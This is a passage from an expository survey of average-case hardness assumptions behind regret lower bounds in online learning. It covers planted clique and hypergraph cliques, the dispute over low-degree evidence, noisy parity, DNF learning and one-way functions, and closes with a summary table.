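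The comparator's second point is also sparse. As β approaches 1/2, only about √d of its d coordinates are nonzero, and the comparator gains about 1 on each of them in every active block, ignoring constants. Online Newton Step incurs regret for all d coordinates after each switch. A stronger lower bound would need a comparator that gains more per switch, perhaps by using more of the coordinates, and whose pattern efficient learners still cannot detect. A better algorithm would have to reuse some of what it learned in earlier segments.

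Assos and colleagues leave open the best rate an efficient learner can achieve and which further conditions on the losses would let such a learner benefit when the comparator returns to an old point.

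## How far the average-case assumptions can be trusted in late 2026

The lower bound of Assos and colleagues is only as reliable as the assumption that planted cliques in hypergraphs are hard to detect. Most computational gaps in online learning similarly depend on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard on random instances. The evidence for these assumptions consists of failed attacks, proofs that large families of algorithms cannot succeed, and reductions between assumptions. It is much stronger for some assumptions than for others.

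### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

The reductions use random instances because they need labels that no learner can predict. An NP-hard graph usually doesn't guarantee this, because an improper learner can score well on it even if no good labeling exists.

Theorists would like to derive the hardness of random instances from P ≠ NP. But *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) points out that standard NP-hardness reductions build their instances from small gadgets, so they turn a random logical formula into a graph that looks nothing like a random graph.

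A theorem also limits a large family of such proofs, those that use nonadaptive reductions. These reductions choose all their random instances before receiving any answers. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) explains that no nonadaptive reduction can derive the hardness of a random NP problem from the worst-case hardness of a problem outside NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly. NP-complete problems lie outside this class unless every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability that can be checked with some fixed advice for each formula length, which few complexity theorists expect.

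### Planted clique and the √n threshold

Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that counting neighbors reveals a planted clique if it has at least order √(n log n) of the graph's n vertices. In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov lowered the required size to order √n. They used the second eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge. Random edges spread their effect over all the eigenvectors, but a clique of 10√n vertices concentrates its effect in the second.

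They also showed how to detect smaller cliques by partial brute force. The method tries every set of s vertices, each time keeping only the vertices connected to all of them. If all s belong to the clique, the remaining graph has about n/2^s vertices but still contains nearly the whole clique, so the clique is 2^(s/2) times larger relative to the square root of the graph's size. Trying every set takes polynomial time if s is constant. But for a clique of n^(1/2−ε) vertices, s must be about 2ε log₂ n, and the number of sets grows faster than any polynomial.

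The algorithms that Kunisky and Mao published in September 2026 count small subgraphs, and their analysis shows why the √n threshold is so hard to beat. In a graph with n vertices, we give each pair of vertices the value 1 if it is an edge and −1 if it is not. For a small graph with v vertices, such as a triangle, we multiply the values along its edges at every possible position in the large graph, then add up the products. In a random graph, the total is near zero and fluctuates by about n^(v/2). A clique of k vertices adds about k^v, because all products inside it are 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about (k/√n)^v. With 10 billion vertices and a clique of 10,000, this is 0.01 for single edges and 0.001 for triangles.

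Kunisky and Mao combine the counts of many shapes. The number of trees with v vertices, suitably weighted, grows like e^v, and their combined signal-to-noise ratio is about (e · k²/n)^(v/2). This grows with v if k is above √(n/e), or about 0.61√n. Denser shapes are more numerous and reveal smaller cliques, but they take longer to count. For any fixed c, the number of shapes that can be counted in time n^c grows only exponentially in v. If k = n^(1/2−ε), each additional vertex reduces the signal by a factor of n^ε, which exponential growth in the number of shapes cannot make up for.

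The new algorithms therefore help only with cliques of order √n. One of them finds cliques of 0.332√n vertices in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. The clique in the example has √n/10 vertices, and detecting it would take about 10^42 steps by the new algorithms' bounds, compared with 10^50 for earlier methods.

For cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices, the known algorithms still take n^O(log n) time. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) treats hardness for quantum computers as a separate assumption. Proofs that classical methods fail do not automatically extend to quantum methods, so the regret bounds concern classical learners.

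### Methods that provably fail

Researchers have proved that four families of algorithms cannot find or detect cliques much smaller than √n:

- **Metropolis dynamics** is a random walk over the cliques of the graph. It adds or removes one vertex at a time and favors larger cliques. Mark Jerrum proved in 1992 that it fails.
- **Statistical-query algorithms** never see the data directly. They ask for averages over independent samples and get answers with small errors. The standard analyses of gradient descent and many convex programs fit this model. Planted clique provides a single graph instead of samples, so the lower bound concerns a related bipartite problem.
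- **Low-degree polynomials** are tests that compute a polynomial in the edge values, typically of degree about log n. They include subgraph counts and most eigenvalue methods.
- **Sum-of-squares relaxations** are a hierarchy of semidefinite programs that extends the kind of program Christiano's learner uses. Level d takes n^O(d) time and tries to prove that a graph has no clique of size k. For any constant d, it fails if k = n^(1/2−ε).

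The link between eigenvalues and polynomials explains why the degree is about log n. Suppose the eigenvalues of a 10-billion-by-10-billion matrix lie between −1 and 1 when there is only noise, and a planted signal adds an eigenvalue of 1.5. The sum of the 58th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 58 in the matrix entries. Noise contributes at most 10 billion to this sum, while the planted eigenvalue contributes about 16 billion.

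These results amount to less than four independent pieces of evidence. The failure of Metropolis dynamics is weak evidence of hardness, because the standard version also fails on cliques of order √n, which other algorithms find. Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that statistical-query and low-degree lower bounds imply each other under fairly mild conditions, and that the sum-of-squares proof contains a low-degree calculation. The sum-of-squares result also concerns proving that a random graph has no large clique, which can be harder than detecting one.

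All three also fail on some easy problems. For example, suppose we want to know whether someone chose a set of random equations modulo 2, with three variables each, to have a common solution. With 1,000 variables in total, Gaussian elimination needs somewhat more than 1,000 equations, but low-degree polynomials need about 1,000^1.5, or 31,600.

### One conjecture instead of many

Papers state the planted clique conjecture in different ways. Some say that no efficient algorithm can find the clique, and others say that none can detect it. They also differ in how often an algorithm must succeed to refute the conjecture. Awasthi and colleagues, for example, assume that no efficient test is right with probability 4/5.

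Some versions of the planted clique assumption are too strong. A 2022 conjecture was that, for certain clique sizes, no efficient test has an advantage above 1/n. A test's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "planted" on graphs with and without a planted clique. But planting a clique of k vertices adds about k²/4 edges, and the number of edges in a random graph fluctuates by about 0.35n, so counting edges gives an advantage of order k²/n. In the example with 10 billion vertices, this is about 0.3 percentage points, far more than 1/n. Hirahara and Shimizu note that this flaw invalidated the results based on the conjecture, and show how to repair them with a weaker assumption.

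They also proved that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent. The proof uses two ways to turn a weak algorithm into a strong one:

1. **Embedding.** Suppose an algorithm finds the clique in only one graph out of a million. We hide our graph at a random place in a larger random graph and run the algorithm on the result. Each new hiding place gives it another chance, and we can easily check whether it has found a clique. The larger graph needs only on the order of 100 times as many vertices to make success likely, so the clique's size relative to √n falls by a constant factor.
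2. **Shrinking.** Suppose a test is right only somewhat more often than chance. We run it on many random subgraphs and take a majority vote. This can reduce the probability of error to exp(−n^γ) for some constant γ > 0.

An efficient algorithm that finds the clique with probability 1/n^c, for any constant c, would lead to one that almost never fails, and so would an efficient test with an advantage of 1/3. Counting edges is also nearly optimal, because if the clique's size varies slightly at random, any efficient test with an advantage of (k²/n) · n^γ would refute the whole conjecture. A 2025 paper by Ansh Nagda and Prasad Raghavendra removed the remaining factor of n^γ, according to Shimizu's own note on the result.

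One of the equivalent statements is that, in the worst case, finding a large clique is hard even in graphs that cannot be compressed much beyond what the clique itself allows. Max-clique is NP-hard without this restriction, so the planted clique conjecture adds only the claim that the problem remains hard on such graphs.

The equivalence does not connect cliques of very different sizes, so cliques of n^0.49 vertices might be easy to detect even if cliques of n^0.1 vertices are hard to detect. Hardness at n^0.1 is enough to show that a gap exists in online local learning, but the nearly tight rate requires hardness at n^0.49.

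### The dispute over low-degree evidence

In recent years, researchers have often argued that a problem is hard by proving that low-degree polynomials fail on it. They compute the low-degree advantage, the largest possible value of

(average of f on planted data − average of f on pure noise) / (standard deviation of f on pure noise)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if this stays bounded for D slightly above log n, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two distributions apart. His conjecture had three conditions. The pure noise must consist of independent entries, the planted distribution must not depend on how we number the vertices, and the test must still work after someone replaces a small constant fraction of the entries with random ones. The last condition excludes Gaussian elimination, which a little noise defeats.

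The low-degree conjecture is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues first refuted a version for quasi-polynomial-time algorithms in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). They hid an error-correcting code in a graph so that polynomials of degree nearly n could not distinguish the graph from noise, but a decoding algorithm detected the code in n^O(log n) time.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. In Mao's construction, every vertex i has a hidden bit string v_i, made by evaluating polynomials of a fixed degree r at a hidden point. Whether vertices i and j share an edge depends on a random bilinear function of v_i and v_j, computed modulo 2. Any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges has exactly the same distribution as coin flips, so the low-degree advantage is zero.

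Mao's test picks on the order of log n vertices as anchors and about √n other vertices. For each of the others, it builds a column from the vertex's edge values with the anchors and many products of those values. In a random graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent modulo 2. In the structured graph, every entry is a polynomial of limited degree in the vertex's hidden point, so the columns lie in a space of far fewer than √n dimensions. Gaussian elimination distinguishes the two cases by computing the rank of the columns.

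The test tolerates noise because each column involves few edges. With 80 anchors, for example, resampling 1% of the edge values leaves about 45% of the columns untouched, and these still depend on each other. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Mao developed the final construction in discussions with GPT 5.6 and reduced the running time with help from GPT 6.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wein lists dozens of problems, including planted clique, community detection and several kinds of hidden structure in matrices, in which low-degree predictions match the best known algorithms. He considers this a resounding success but warns that it is hard to tell whether a new problem belongs to the same class. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method is exactly right for n-bit strings in which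 the order of the bits does not matter. If the low-degree advantage vanishes, adding noise makes the two distributions nearly identical, so no algorithm, however slow, can tell them apart. For matrices, the paper rules out only tests that count a subgraph of constant size, which does not cover eigenvalue methods.

No one has found a general condition that excludes all the counterexamples. Mao suggests that a repaired low-degree conjecture must rule out algebraic structure that survives noise. Requiring symmetry is not enough, because his counterexample is symmetric, but the conjecture fails more easily without it. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives noisy systems of equations modulo 2 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, although the low-degree method predicts exponential time. Researchers still use the method. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026), published in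 the same month as Mao's result, relies on an informal version of the conjecture for "natural" problems.

The graphs that refuted Hopkins's conjecture contain a hidden algebraic rule, which a planted clique lacks. The low-degree method also fails for other reasons. Buhai and colleagues, for example, also built random matrices whose largest eigenvalue reveals the hidden structure even though low-degree polynomials cannot detect it. But the entries of their pure-noise matrices depend on each other, unlike the edges of a random graph. Mao's test does not provide a way to find a clique, and the failure of direct attempts going back more than 30 years supports the planted clique conjecture independently of the low-degree method. The dispute matters more for newer assumptions supported mainly by low-degree bounds.

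Planted clique also fails Hopkins's noise condition, because resampling even a few edges destroys the clique. This matters little for the regret bounds. If we resample 10% of all pairs, 95% of the pairs inside the former clique are still edges. In the test of Awasthi and colleagues, a good labeling then scores about 0.95 × 64%, or 61%, still well above the 50.5% threshold. In the reduction of Assos and colleagues, the comparator can scale down its second point by 10% and keep about 81% of its former advantage. Both lower bounds therefore still hold if we assume only that these noisier cliques are hard to detect. This is a safer assumption, since anyone who can detect noisy cliques can also detect clean ones by adding the noise first.

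### Planted cliques in hypergraphs

There is less evidence for the hypergraph version of the planted clique assumption. Luo and Zhang (2020) proved in *Tensor Clustering with Planted Structures* that Metropolis dynamics and low-degree polynomials fail on cliques much smaller than √n. Alaluusua and Kumar (2026) note in *Planted clique detection and recovery from the hypergraph adjacency matrix* that a matching sum-of-squares lower bound is still an open problem.

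Another algorithm studied for hypergraphs uses only the number of edges that contain each pair of vertices. Suppose every edge joins r vertices. A clique of k vertices adds about k^(r−2) to the count for each pair inside it, which produces an eigenvalue of order k^(r−1). The noise in each count is about n^((r−2)/2), and its largest eigenvalue is of order n^((r−1)/2). The signal exceeds the noise when k is above order √n, whatever r is, so the threshold is the same as for graphs, although this method discards most of the information in the hypergraph.

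An algorithm that finds cliques in graphs would also find them in hypergraphs. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026) describes how to fix r − 2 vertices and connect two others whenever all r form a hyperedge. If the fixed vertices belong to the clique, the resulting graph contains nearly the whole clique, and there are only polynomially many sets of r − 2 vertices to try. Luo and Zhang wanted a reduction in the other direction, which would make the two problems equally hard, but several attempts failed. The hypergraph assumption could therefore be false even if the ordinary planted clique conjecture is true.

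The assumption also becomes riskier as r, the number of vertices per edge, grows. Fixing one vertex turns a problem with r + 1 vertices per edge into one with r, so a fast algorithm that finds cliques for r = 4 would also work for every larger r, while one for r = 6 might not work for r = 4. The bound of Assos and colleagues needs only r = 4 when k and d grow at the same rate, but their construction needs r = 6 or more for other rates, such as k = d² or k = d^(3/4).

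Exhaustive search is also faster for random hypergraphs than for random graphs. A random hypergraph's largest clique has only order (log n)^(1/(r−1)) vertices, so searching all sets slightly larger than that takes n^O((log n)^(1/(r−1))) time, which is still more than polynomial. A learner that takes this long could have lower regret than Assos and colleagues' bound without contradicting the assumption.

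### Planted dense subgraphs, noisy parities and DNF formulas

The evidence for the planted dense subgraph assumption is mostly low-degree in the range that Awasthi and colleagues use, where the edge probabilities shrink as the graph grows. Brennan and Bresler mention reductions from planted clique to some versions of the problem. The fastest known algorithm takes time 2^(m^Θ(ε)) on m vertices, where ε measures how much sparser the subgraph is than the point at which detection becomes easy. An attack on very sparse graphs would barely weaken the regret bound, which is strongest when the edge probability is m^(−α) with α close to 0 and rules out nothing when α = 1/2.

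For learning parity with noise on n-bit strings, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n/log n) by adding together far fewer noisy labels than Gaussian elimination does. With 1,000 bits and 12.5% noise, we can divide each string into five blocks of 200 bits. We add pairs of strings that agree on the first block, which makes that block zero, then do the same for the next three blocks. Each remaining label is a sum of 16 original labels instead of about 500, and it is correct with probability 50.5%, which is enough to learn from. However, finding the matching pairs takes about 2^200 examples.

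Recent progress concerns a sparse version of the problem, in which each example involves only a few bits. Havlicek and colleagues cite a quantum algorithm that takes about the fourth root of the best classical time then known. They also cite a 2026 classical algorithm that reduces this advantage to a square root when each example involves a large enough constant number of bits. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time in the range where researchers believe the problem is hard. The lower bound for adversarial MDPs uses the dense version.

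Judged by running time, the assumption that DNF formulas are hard to learn is the most vulnerable of the three. The algorithm of Klivans and Servedio takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)). For n = 1,000, n^(1/3) is 10, compared with about 100 for n/log₂ n, though both exponents have additional factors. The evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists comes from assumptions about random logical formulas and local pseudorandom generators. A fast algorithm for DNF formulas would remove one reason to think that sleeping experts has no efficient learner, but it would not produce one. Agnostic learning of disjunctions, which the reduction requires, could still be hard.

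### One-way functions

Blum's 1990 separation needs only the existence of one-way functions, which is the safest of these assumptions because several of the others imply it. In the note, Shimizu describes how planted clique gives a one-way function that takes a random graph and a random set of k vertices and adds every missing edge within the set. This is easy to compute, but inverting it would reveal a clique. Parity with noise also gives a one-way function, because it is easy to produce noisy labels from a known secret but assumed to be hard to recover the secret from them.

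Breaking one candidate one-way function would not refute the assumption that one-way functions exist. A large quantum computer could factor the product of two primes, for example, but no known quantum algorithm solves planted clique or parity with noise in polynomial time. If no one-way functions existed, the hardness assumptions for planted clique and parity with noise would also be false.

| Assumption | Regret bounds that depend on it | Best known algorithm | What would fall if it were false |
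|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Efficient learners err in about half of all rounds on Blum's class | Trying all keys; faster methods for some candidates | Blum's separation, and the planted clique and parity assumptions with the bounds that use them |
| Planted cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices are hard to detect | No regret of order √(nL^β T) for β < 1 in online local learning | n^O(log n) | The nearly tight rate for many labels, and the hypergraph assumption; a smaller gap survives if tiny cliques remain hard |
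| The same in hypergraphs with r ≥ 4 vertices per edge | Regret of at least (k√d)^(1−o(1)) against a comparator with two points | n^O((log n)^(1/(r−1))) | The gap for exp-concave losses; online local learning is unaffected |
| Planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect | The online local learning bound, extended to quasi-polynomial learners under a stronger version | 2^(m^Θ(ε)) on m vertices | The extension to slower learners; the polynomial-time bound survives through planted clique |
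| Parity with noise is hard to learn | No regret of the form p(n) · T^(1−c) in adversarial MDPs | 2^O(n/log n) | The evidence that learners need exponential time when many steps are adversarial |
| DNF formulas are hard to learn | No regret of the form p(n) · T^(1−c) for sleeping experts or routes with closed roads | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | The main evidence for these bounds, unless agnostic learning of disjunctions is hard for another reason |
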